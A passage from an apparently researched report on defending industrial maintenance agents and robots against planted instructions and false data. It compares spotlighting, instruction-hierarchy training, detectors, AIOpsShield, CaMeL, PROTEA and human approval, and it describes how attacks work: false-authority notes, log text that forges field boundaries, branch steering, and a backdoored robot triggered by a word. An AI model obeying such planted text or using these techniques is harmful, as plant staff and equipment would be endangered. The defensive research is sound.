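The warning worked almost perfectly for Gemini and Qwen but less well for GPT-4o. When the command spelled out the sorting rule, GPT-4o still obeyed two of the notes in every trial. One said the correct basket was out of use, and the other said not to use it. These two notes account for about half of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o.

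Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that a warning helps models that already reason openly about notes, as Gemini often did, more than models that usually don't mention them, like GPT-4o. The evidence for this is thin, since Qwen mentioned even fewer notes than GPT-4o but resisted every attack once warned.

Shah's instruction to report findings but not carry out fixes stopped most models from running planted commands. It also stopped every model from running dangerous commands on harmless records. It may have worked well because it narrows the agent's task and doesn't require the agent to judge who wrote a piece of text.

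Both kinds of instruction take almost no effort to add. But a robot told to ignore all instructions in its surroundings might also ignore a genuine notice not to restart a pump.

### Marking untrusted text

In 2024, Hines and colleagues proposed a more systematic approach called spotlighting. The software marks untrusted text to show the model where it begins and ends. It can put special markers around the text, insert a symbol between the words, or convert the text to another encoding. The system prompt then instructs the model to treat marked text as data and not to follow instructions in it.

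The closest trial on logs is by Pandey and Bhujang. They put each log field between named tags and told GPT-4o mini that the contents were untrusted data. They then combined the tags with either a filter that replaced suspicious phrases or a rule that limited the model's answer to a few fixed labels or sentences. The table shows attack success rates for the two kinds of planted text that had worked best without protection.

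| Task and planted text | No protection | Tags | Tags and phrase filter | Tags and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling, false claim of authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Labelling, imitation of the log's structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarising, false claim of authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarising, imitation of the log's structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommending, false claim of authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
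| Recommending, imitation of the log's structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Tags greatly reduced the effect of false claims of authority on labels but did little against text that imitated the log's structure. Such text can include something that looks like the end of a field, so the model may stop treating what follows as untrusted. Pandey and Bhujang recommend escaping the contents of each field, which means rewriting any characters that could pass for a tag. This stops exact forgeries, but an approximate one might still work on a language model.

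Restricting the model's answers to a fixed set of labels did not stop it from choosing the wrong one. Attacks that claimed false authority succeeded 33% of the time with fixed labels, compared with 15% with tags alone. The restriction applies only after the model has read the planted text, so it prevents strange wording in the answer but not a wrong label.

The study reports that average attack success fell from 26.6% without protection to 11.8% with fixed answers. Those averages include two kinds of text that rarely or never worked. For the six rows in the table, the average is 50.5% without protection, 33.2% with tags alone, 22.5% with the filter and 23.5% with fixed answers.

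Marking should be easy to add to maintenance software, because the database already records which fields contain free text. However, marking would not stop an agent from treating a false repair report as true.

### Models trained to rank instructions by source

Developers can also train the model itself to prioritise some instructions over others. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an order in which the developer's instructions come first, the user's second, and anything in retrieved material last. The model trains on examples in which these sources conflict and learns to follow the one with higher priority.

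Companies now combine this with training against automated attackers, and their published results have improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model also resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override higher-ranked instructions.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives an attack success rate of zero for browser agents across 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

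The security firm Gray Swan tests models from both companies. The table shows the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The figures for the two companies' models may not be strictly comparable, because the attacks and safeguards may have differed. OpenAI's result for Astra covers 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer, with safeguards on.

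None of these tests seems to have used plant logs, work orders or photographs of signs, and resistance to injection can vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced that chance to 57.1%. An agent that reads an HMI from screenshots is more like the graphical-screen case, although newer models would probably do better.

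TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that such percentages are not the probability of a real breach. For example, Astra failed on 0.21% of attempts. If an agent met a fresh attack of the same quality every morning for a year, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.9979^365 ≈ 0.54

A single planted note that stays in the records would be much less dangerous than this suggests, because a model that ignores it once will probably ignore it again.

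Training of this kind is probably the most useful of these defences against planted instructions, and a company gets it by using a recent model. It does much less against false data, as Choi and colleagues found with forged records.

### Injection detectors

An injection detector is a separate model that reads a piece of text and estimates whether it contains a planted instruction. If the detector flags the text, the software can block it before the agent reads it.

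Pasquini and colleagues ran three detectors on every line their agents received. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed all the plausible false diagnoses, and DataSentinel, an academic detector, caught 15%. None of the three flagged a harmless line.

Shah got similar results with 32 pieces of text planted in cloud logs. Microsoft's detector caught one, an open-source detector from ProtectAI caught one, and Google's Model Armor caught none. Shah could not score Amazon's product because it did not inspect the results of tool calls. With only 32 texts, a detector that caught none could still have a true detection rate of up to about 10%, which would still be too low to rely on.

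The detectors recognised the same planted texts when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Shah concludes that timestamps, error levels and service names make a command look like ordinary operational material. Pasquini and colleagues put more weight on the meaning of the text, since a false diagnosis doesn't resemble the explicit commands that detectors learn to recognise. Both explanations may be right. Scanning only the field an outsider can write to might help with the formatting problem, but neither study tested this.

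Injected instructions would be hard to detect in plant records because the records contain so many genuine instructions. If a plant produced 1,000 notes a week and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, staff would have to check about ten genuine notes every week, and in most weeks they would find no attack. A false repair report might never be flagged because it contains no instruction.

### Covering text in images

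Covering text was the only defence that stopped every attack on all three models that Samarakoon and colleagues tested. Text-recognition software found the writing in each photograph and painted over it in a plain colour before the model received the image.

The result depends on the software detecting the note. The team used printed notes at a fixed place on the table, which are easier to detect than handwriting on a curved pipe. A vision-language model might read writing that the detection software misses.

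With the text covered, the robot still correctly planned its ordinary task of sorting fruit, but that task doesn't require reading. An inspection robot with the same defence couldn't read the pump's nameplate or the numbers on its gauge. Software could cover all text except the nameplate, but a false nameplate would then still reach the model.

Degrading the whole picture has a similar drawback, because blurring that makes a planted note unreadable may also make a gauge unreadable. *Reading Between the Pixels* tested four models on harmful requests shown as images. Heavy degradation cut the attack success rate by 34 to 96%, and requests in very small print almost never worked. Rotating the image cut the success rate by 50% for one model but had no effect on GPT-4o, so a defence that works for one model may fail for another.

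The same study found that harmful requests worked more often as typed text than as images for GPT-4o (36% compared with 8%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (47% compared with 22%). Li, Kang and colleagues found the opposite with simulated household robots, where text in the scene worked better than a direct instruction. If the first result holds more widely, software that copies writing from a picture into the model's typed input could make a planted note more dangerous.

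### A second call to check the plan

Samarakoon and colleagues' defence called the same model a second time, with no memory of the first call, and gave it the photograph, the original command and the proposed plan. The model checked whether the plan followed the command and returned a corrected plan if it did not.

The checker saw the same hostile note as the planner, so some notes fooled it too. The remaining failures with Gemini mostly involved notes presented as safety or calibration notices, while those with GPT-4o mostly involved notes claiming authority. The second call helped more than a second independent chance to resist would have. If GPT-4o had a 27% chance of obeying a note in each of two independent calls, about 7% of attacks would get past both, but only 4.1% did. Checking whether a plan matches a command may be easier than making a plan with a distracting note in view.

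Checking whether an agent's answer fits the user's command is less useful when the attacker supplies a false fact. Suppose an engineer asks whether a pump needs service, and a false repair report leads the agent to answer that service can wait. The answer fits the command, so the checker would not flag it unless it also tested the report's accuracy.

### Sanitising log fields

Pasquini and colleagues designed a defence for logs called AIOpsShield, which removes text that outsiders could have written without trying to judge whether it is hostile. It relies on three properties of telemetry:

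- The kinds of entry that an application can produce are fixed, and its developers can list them in advance.
- Entries have a regular structure, so software can separate the parts that outsiders supply from the rest.
- Text supplied by outsiders is rarely needed to find the cause of a fault.

Most of the work happens before the agent goes into service:

1. Software lists the places where the public can send data to the application, and staff add any that it has missed.
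2. It sends a harmless, unique string through each of them, then searches all the logs, measurements and traces for that string. Wherever the string turns up, an outsider could place text.
3. For each such entry, a language model writes a template that separates the fixed wording from the variable parts and names each part. For strictly structured data, ordinary code does this.
4. The software tests each template from loosely structured text on entries containing random characters and asks the model to try again if it fails. Pasquini and colleagues recommend that a person also checks the templates.

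AIOpsShield sits between the telemetry and the agent. When an entry matches a template, it replaces each untrusted part with a neutral name, such as "User#12". Identical text always gets the same name, so the agent can still see that one user caused 50 errors. Engineers can still read the original entry.

The team made 84 templates for the social network, 12 for the hotel site and 132 for the online shop, then repeated the attacks that had succeeded 90% of the time. None succeeded. However, AIOpsShield had looked for exposed fields with the same search tool that the attack used to reach them. The test therefore shows that the replacement works, but provides little evidence about exposed fields that the tool would miss. Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage here because they can inspect the application's code, while an attacker usually cannot.

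To measure the effect on normal work, the team gave a GPT-4.1 agent 12 tasks involving real faults and ran each task three times with AIOpsShield and three times without. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 of 36 without it. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the defence does no harm. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 23 percentage points, and the agent never solved five of the tasks with or without the defence. The tasks also covered only two kinds of fault, a wrong port setting and an unregistered database user, and text typed by visitors was unlikely to help with either.

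AIOpsShield should suit a plant's automatic alarm log, where an engineer has written nearly all the messages in advance. It would work poorly on maintenance notes, because the agent needs the text that people type as evidence. If a technician writes that a bearing sounds rough, replacing the remark with "Comment#12" protects the agent from a planted instruction but also hides the fault. AIOpsShield would also leave a false vibration reading unchanged unless its setup had marked the reading as untrusted. In that case, the agent would lose data it needs to do its job.

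### The wet paint problem

Removing text can also be unsafe. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* that a robot has to obey some of the writing around it. The robot should keep its gripper away from a wall with a wet-paint sign, even if its user never mentioned paint, but it should carry on working when a poster on the same wall tells people to stop and look around.

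The team built a test that scores both kinds of mistake. Each case had a picture, an instruction from the user, and a piece of text added to the picture. A good agent should nearly always follow helpful text, which gave a legitimate warning or restriction, and almost never follow misleading text, which proposed a different or harmful task. The test had 250 picture-editing cases and 100 with a simulated household robot. Software counted the added text as followed if the agent's plan was closer to the goal in the text than to the user's goal.

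The proposed defence uses three model calls:

1. The first call lists all the text and symbols in the picture.
2. The second compares this list with the user's instruction and with safety rules for the setting, and decides whether the text is helpful or misleading.
3. The third makes the plan. It follows the text if the second call judged it helpful, and ignores it otherwise.

The table shows how often each model followed the text. The figures appear to come from the picture-editing cases, where the helpful text was a copyright notice or a request not to edit the picture.

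| Model | Misleading text, no defence | Misleading text, three calls | Helpful text, no defence | Helpful text, three calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3 8B | 3.0% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 91.0% |
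| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

GPT-5 would score perfectly on a test that used only attacks, but it also ignored nearly all the legitimate notices. Most of the models could read the text when asked, so they failed because they did not use it in their plans. Kim found a similar pattern with diagnoses, where the set-up that best resisted bad advice also missed good advice most often.

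A simple filter treated all writing in the picture as hostile and removed it. With GPT-4o, the agent then followed none of the misleading text, but also none of the helpful text, for all seven ways of wording or presenting the text. On the same cases, the three calls limited the agent to following 0.7% to 5.3% of the misleading text and preserved 81% to 100% of the helpful text.

Listing the text without judging it made some models follow misleading text more often. Gemini's rate rose from 5.5% to 36.0% and Claude's from 11.5% to 29.1%, probably because the list drew attention to words that the models would otherwise have passed over. The second call is therefore essential, but its verdicts are sometimes wrong. They were correct in 99.2% of cases with GPT-4o and 96.0% with Claude. At these rates, a robot that passed 200 pieces of writing on an inspection round would receive about two wrong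 verdicts with GPT-4o and eight with Claude.

A wrong verdict could be serious because, when the text counts as helpful, the third call gives the planner only that text and leaves out the user's instruction. An attacker who gets one hostile sign past the second call would therefore control the whole plan. The design also gives a single verdict, which seems awkward when a wall has a real warning next to a planted order.

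The three calls also did poorly against carefully designed invisible changes to the image, which contain no text to list. The attack still succeeded in 56% of cases, compared with 94% without a defence. Ordinary image compression reduced the success rate to 4%. The invisible changes had almost no effect on the other models tested, and the attacker needed full access to the target model.

Chang and colleagues also demonstrated the wet paint case with a real robot arm. A user asked it to put a toy rabbit in a box, and a handwritten note nearby warned that the paint was not dry. GPT-4o ignored the warning unless the defence was in use, in which case it raised an alert. In another scene, words in an artwork made the unprotected robot refuse a legitimate request, while the protected robot completed it. These are single demonstrations, so they give no success rate.

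The defence cannot generally tell a true warning from a false one. A notice planted to keep a robot away from a pump may read exactly like one from the maintenance team, and dry paint can look much like wet paint in a photograph. Alerting a person is sensible whether the warning is true or false, since a technician can check the pump or ask who put up the notice. But an attacker could still use a false notice to delay an inspection, as a false fault notice delayed food deliveries in the simulated kitchen.

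### Attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that many published defences became much weaker when attackers adapted to them. Shah also cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested.

The trials on signs and logs mostly used fixed attacks. Samarakoon and colleagues used the same 20 notes with and without each defence, and Pandey and Bhujang used the same four kinds of text. Their results are therefore better evidence about an unprepared attacker than about one who knows the defence and can practise against it. In the simulated nuclear plant, newly written attacks succeeded much more often than replayed ones, although the rates came from different sessions.

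Attackers would probably gain less by adapting to AIOpsShield than to a detector or Chang and colleagues' second call. Those defences read the planted text, so an attacker can keep rewording it until it gets through. Rewording doesn't help in a field that AIOpsShield replaces, so the attacker would have to find a field that its setup had missed.

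## Trials of defences that check measurements and limit actions

A false repair report or vibration reading can still mislead an agent protected by filters and training against planted instructions. Engineers can limit the damage by restricting what the agent can do. They can also try to catch the falsehood by checking the data, or the agent's plan, against other evidence.

### Separating planning from reading

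In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, which splits an agent's work between two language models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. The plan is a short program. Ordinary software runs it, tracks where each value came from, and checks security rules before each tool call.

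For the pump, the plan might be:

1. Read the latest vibration value.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether the notes report a new bearing since that reading.
3. If the vibration is above 4.5 and there is no new bearing, create a work order.
4. Otherwise, report that the pump can wait.

A planted line in a note cannot add a fifth step, such as cancelling other work orders, because the privileged model wrote the plan without seeing the note. But a false reading of 2.8 or a false repair report leads to step 4. The decision is supposed to depend on readings and repair reports, so the software does not block them. A planted line could also make the quarantined model answer the question in step 2 wrongly, which would do about as much harm as a false fact.

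Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this weakness branch steering. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's existing paths is taken but cannot create new ones. They also found a gap in systems with several agents. One agent may correctly treat a note as data but then copy its text into a request to a second agent, which treats the whole request as its user's instruction. Their extended version, multi-CaMeL, closes this gap by making agents pass instructions and data to each other separately.

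The team measured how much each version hindered the agents' normal work on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks such as finding which of a chiller's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. The table shows the share of 112 tasks that the agents completed when there were no attacks, with margins of error of about 6 to 9 percentage points.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
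|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

With CaMeL in each agent, GPT-5.5 lost so few tasks that the difference could be chance, while Fable 5 lost about a fifth of all tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that more capable models tend to cope better. This fits the multi-CaMeL results fairly well, but Fable 5 lost more tasks than GPT-4.1 did when each agent had CaMeL.

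Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to finish the plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can investigate when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan allowed for it. In several tasks, an agent that could not find data for the requested machine or period returned data for a similar one, and the main agent carried on without noticing. Even without an attacker, a maintenance agent that made this mistake could assess one pump using another pump's vibration data.

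The team tested security on a different set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with 949 attacks per model. Without CaMeL, the attack success rate was 36.1% for GPT-4.1, 24.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% for Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5. With CaMeL in each agent, the rate was 0.5% or less for every model, and with multi-CaMeL it was zero.

CaMeL therefore had a drawback but no measured benefit for GPT-5.5, although the team warns that stronger attacks might succeed against the model. CaMeL's protection should hold up better against new wording than a model's training does, because it does not require the model to recognise an attack. However, the software must track untrusted data correctly, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can miss some indirect influences.

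*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes branch steering, in which a fake button on a screen, for example, can lead an agent down a dangerous path that its plan allows. The paper tests redundant checks as a partial remedy. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, which fixes in advance what the agent may do on each path. COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks in four published test sets.

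COBRA's approach is suited to stopping attacks that need an unusual action, such as sending data to a stranger. It would probably do little in the worn pump case, because the agent must be allowed to report that a pump can wait.

### Read-only access and fixed limits

The simplest limit is to give the agent no way to change anything in the plant. In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC give the example of a predictive maintenance system with read-only access to plant data. They also prefer designs in which the plant's network pushes data to the AI system, so the system needs no standing connection into that network. An attacker who takes over the agent then cannot use it to reach the controllers.

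An agent without write access obviously can't open a valve, but it can still give bad advice, as the restricted agents in Kearns's medical application did.

A system can limit an agent to a fixed list of actions. Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, using a gateway that connects small devices to a network. Language models proposed responses to attacks, such as blocking a device or isolating part of the network. Ordinary code then made the final choice from ten approved measures and rejected combinations that conflicted or needed too much computing power.

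In tests with workloads of 500 and 1,000 decisions, using recorded attack traffic, the system never activated conflicting measures. This is reassuring but unsurprising, since the code exists to reject such conflicts. It does not ensure that the chosen measure is appropriate. If false data made a legitimate device look malicious, the code could still accept a decision to block it. Similarly, a limit on pump speed in a plant would prevent a dangerous speed but not an unnecessary stop.

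### Independent shutdown systems

A safety shutdown system stops equipment when a measurement passes a fixed limit, whatever the normal controls or the agent are doing. Ideally it has its own sensor, controller and means of cutting the power or closing a valve. If a false repair report persuades the agent to leave the worn bearing alone, a separate vibration switch can still stop the pump before the bearing breaks up. The plant still loses the use of the pump and may have to pay for a larger repair.

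A shutdown system adds more protection if its failures are independent of the agent's. Suppose an attack fools the agent 10% of the time and the shutdown system fails to act 1% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, both happen in 0.1% of attacks. But if the shutdown system reads the same spoofed sensor as the agent, it will miss the fault whenever the false value is below its limit, and both could fail in close to 10% of attacks.

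Attackers may also target the shutdown system. In the 2026 campaign against US water and energy systems, attackers disabled critical alarms and shutdowns in some controllers. A shutdown function in the same PLC as the normal controls gives less protection against such an attack than one in separate equipment.

CISA and ASD's ACSC say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. They also want AI systems to have failsafes that return control to conventional automation or to people. Lee and colleagues' simulation of a nuclear plant supports the first recommendation, since attackers made teams of AI operators lose safety functions. But the researchers did not compare those teams with a conventional shutdown system under the same attacks.

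### Comparing sensors with each other and with physics

A false vibration reading is easier to catch if a second sensor measures the same bearing, or if temperature and motor current show that something is wrong. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. In Xia's simulated power grid, agents usually avoided unsafe decisions by reading meters the attacker could not alter, which offers some support for this advice.

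Ordinary software can make such comparisons before the agent sees the data. The residual test is one example, and the figures below show how well it can work for the tank with three thermometers. They assume normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The earlier threshold, which has a false alarm rate of 5%, is compared with a stricter one of about 3.7, which has a rate of 0.1%.

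| False data | Detected, with 5% false alarms | Detected, with 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One thermometer off by 2 degrees | 29% | 3% |
| One thermometer off by 3 degrees | 58% | 14% |
| One thermometer off by 5 degrees | 96% | 69% |
| All three off by the same amount | 5% | 0.1% |

If the software ran the test every hour, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean about one false alarm a day, and a 0.1% rate about one every six weeks. The stricter threshold makes the alarms more believable but also makes it much easier for an attacker to make small changes undetected. When all three thermometers shift together, the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate.

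These rates are calculated, and they would probably be worse in a real plant because sensors drift and the plant's behaviour changes when someone replaces a part or switches products. A detector that flags every such change will produce many more false alarms, but one that keeps adjusting to new conditions may also adjust to a slow attack.

An alarm helps only if the agent, or the software around it, uses it properly. The software could withhold a suspect reading or send the case to a person. If it only adds a warning to the context, the agent might ignore it, as Kim's models often ignored a correct diagnosis. Kim's bearing tests are more encouraging, since evidence specific to the fault made most models harder to mislead.

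### Signatures and records of origin

A device can also attach a digital signature to each reading, using a key that only the device holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the reading came from that device and that nobody has changed it since. Dorzhiev pointed out that authenticating the robot's internal messages would have stopped the false lidar readings in that experiment.

A signature shows where data came from, but the data can still be false. If someone warms a thermometer with a heat gun, the thermometer will sign a false temperature. Maintenance software will correctly record who wrote a repair report even if the technician lied in it. It also matters which device does the signing. Stuxnet took over the controllers, so if they had signed their output, the false readings would have carried valid signatures.

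Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose keeping signed records of everything that enters or leaves an agent's context and memory. Each record includes the source of the text and a hash, which is a short code that software calculates from the record's content. The records form a chain:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

Here r_i is the new record, h_(i−1) is the previous hash and H is the function that calculates the new hash. If somebody alters or deletes an old record, the hashes after it no longer match. The agent cannot edit the log, so it cannot hide what it read, even if it has been fooled.

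Shah and Kathrotia tested their design on 240 multi-step runs with deliberate faults. The records helped locate the original cause of a failure and revealed problems that did not show up in logs of tool calls alone. Such records would make it easier to investigate a suspected attack on a maintenance agent, since investigators would have a reliable copy of the note that misled it.

Recording where a claim came from can also prevent some mistakes. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of agents that condense their memories. In 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system, the agent kept a claim but lost the limits its source had placed on it. Storing a label with each claim eliminated the unauthorised actions that resulted. Without such labels, an agent could come to remember a contractor's guess about a bearing as an established fact.

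The labels do not show whether the guess was right. Shah and Kathrotia say that ordinary code can check the truth of a stored claim only when there is a test with a known answer, and they leave other cases as an open problem. Programmers often have such tests for their code, but a plant may be able to check a repair report only by inspecting the pump.

### Checking each step of a robot's plan

PROTEA, a defence from Binghamton University, uses a language model to judge whether a robot's plan is safe. The team designed it to catch harmful plans from a robot whose language model has been trained to respond to a hidden trigger word, not to handle planted signs or false readings. *AI Robots Fall Prey to Trigger Words* (gHale, 2026) reports that the researchers demonstrated this attack before looking for a defence. When the trigger word appeared in a command to cut an apple, the robot targeted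 a fake hand instead.

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks a robot's plan one action at a time. The software first removes objects unrelated to the plan from the description of the scene. A language model then judges the first action, and a second call to the model predicts how that action would change the scene. The process repeats for each action, and the software stops the robot if the judge finds one harmful. This allows it to detect that throwing away a cardboard box is harmful if the robot put somebody's medicine in it several steps earlier.

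The team tested PROTEA on household plans from a simulator. They started with 750 harmless plans and made harmful versions by inserting actions from a set of 91 harmful behaviours, sometimes spread among many ordinary steps. For comparison, the same models judged each whole plan at once. In the table, recall is the share of harmful plans that the judge caught, and precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful.

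| Model | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3 mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

Both methods judged the same plans, but for these three models, checking each step caught no more harmful plans overall and caused many more false alarms. Based on the table, false alarms roughly doubled with GPT-4o mini, rose about sixfold with Grok-3 mini and rose more than eightfold with GPT-OSS-120B. The judges objected to actions that looked suspicious only in isolation, such as walking towards a bin, or that were merely wasteful, such as throwing away clean towels.

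PROTEA did help three other models, which had caught only 51% to 79% of the harmful plans when they evaluated each plan as a whole. It was also better at detecting the loss of important items, the hardest type of harm to catch. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method based on the model. All six models are fairly old, so a plant would have to repeat the comparison with the models it uses.

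PROTEA might catch a dangerous plan that resulted from a planted sign, because it judges the actions and not the reason for them. A false description of the scene would be much harder to catch, because PROTEA's judge treats the initial description as correct and then predicts each change instead of observing it. If a sensor wrongly reports that a box is empty, throwing the box away looks safe.

Ma and colleagues object more broadly to checking only before a robot acts, because the same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another, and the state may change while the robot is moving. A robot that checked its surroundings again after every step could catch some of these changes, but it would still depend on its camera and other sensors.

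### Checking a command against a forecast

*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes an industrial version of this idea, using recorded data from SWaT, an experimental water treatment plant. The aim was to keep the level in one tank from getting too high. TimesFM, Google's model for forecasting measurements over time, predicts the level for the next 24 steps. If the predicted level is too high, a language model proposes three ways to drain the tank. Software rejects proposals outside fixed limits, calculates the effect of the others, and chooses the one with the lowest predicted peak.

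The calculation is simple. If ŷ_t is the forecast level at step t, and the proposal removes d millimetres per step for n steps, the new forecast is

ŷ_t − d(t + 1) while the tank drains, and ŷ_t − dn afterwards

The system prevented 5 of 15 simulated breaches. With two other forecasting models, it prevented 4 and 2. With only 15 trials, these differences could easily be due to chance. The limits allowed the system to remove at most 60 millimetres in the first step, so some of the breaches may have been impossible to prevent.

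Gopali and colleagues also report that the system never carried out a physically invalid action. The fixed limits are probably the main reason. Under the formula, any permitted draining lowers every forecast value, so the forecast can be used to rank proposals but will never show that draining makes things worse. With a fuller model of the plant, the system might reject a proposal that would, for example, overfill the next tank.

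The test also shows why a forecast cannot replace a check on the sensor, since a forecast that starts from a false reading may seem to confirm it. The researchers simulated attacks, including types they call sensor bias and sensor corruption, by altering the level readings that the forecasting model received. In those cases the real level might have been normal, so draining the tank could have been the wrong response.

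### Human approval

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend limiting AI control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. They warn that when an AI system acts directly on a process, a problem can grow before operators notice it. A person who must approve each work order can ask a colleague about the bearing or go and look at the pump, which most agents cannot do.

How much this helps depends on how often the person approves a bad recommendation:

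harmful approvals = P(agent fooled) × P(person approves, given that the agent is fooled)

Suppose, for illustration, that attacks fool the agent 20% of the time. If the engineer catches half of the resulting recommendations, 10% of attacks succeed. If the agent's explanation is so convincing that the engineer catches only one in ten, 18% succeed. The engineer's catch rate has to be measured in tests with misled agents, because an engineer who is good at spotting ordinary mistakes may do worse against a deliberate falsehood with a plausible explanation.

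Misled agents in Pasquini's and Choi's studies gave convincing explanations, which is a reason to worry about this number, but neither study measured it. In both cases, a person checking the agent's conclusion would be getting help from the same agent that the attacker had misled.

The same problem affects the agencies' advice that operators ask AI systems to document their reasoning. An explanation can reveal a mistake in logic, but the logic can be sound even when the repair report it relies on is false. Showing the engineer the vibration history and the stores record directly would probably help more. The agencies say it is an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial plants.

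Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. In their first demonstration, veganmosfet assumed this fatigue but did not measure it. False alarms could have a similar effect, because operators could easily miss a single real attack among them. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore want false alarms to be rare and to come with enough context for operators to act on them.

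A plant could reduce the burden of approvals by requiring them only when a mistake would be serious. For a maintenance agent, that should include some decisions to do nothing. If people approve only new work orders, nobody reviews a false report that leads the agent to leave a worn pump unrepaired.

### Later guidance and the return to manual work

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced further guidance on AI agents jointly with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* covers agents in general, so it supplements the December guidance on industrial plants. According to NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* page, the new guidance covers risks from an agent's own behaviour as well as outside threats.

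According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the new guidance strongly recommends restricting agents' access to sensitive data and critical systems. *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, from the law firm A&O Shearman, adds that companies should introduce agents gradually, starting with lower-risk tasks.

Attacks on Kearns's medical application succeeded less often after the redesign, which provides some experimental support for restricting access. Introducing AI systems gradually is also sensible because it limits the harm from early mistakes. But a maintenance agent could work well for months on accurate data and still accept the first false repair report it received. The December guidance recommends testing AI systems away from live equipment first, but such tests would reveal this weakness only if they included false notes and readings.

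The advice to fall back on conventional automation or manual work also assumes that a plant can still operate that way. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The figure reflects respondents' beliefs, not the results of a drill. It also concerns whole operations, and a plant whose agent only recommends repairs could return to its old maintenance schedule much more easily, as long as it still had the staff.
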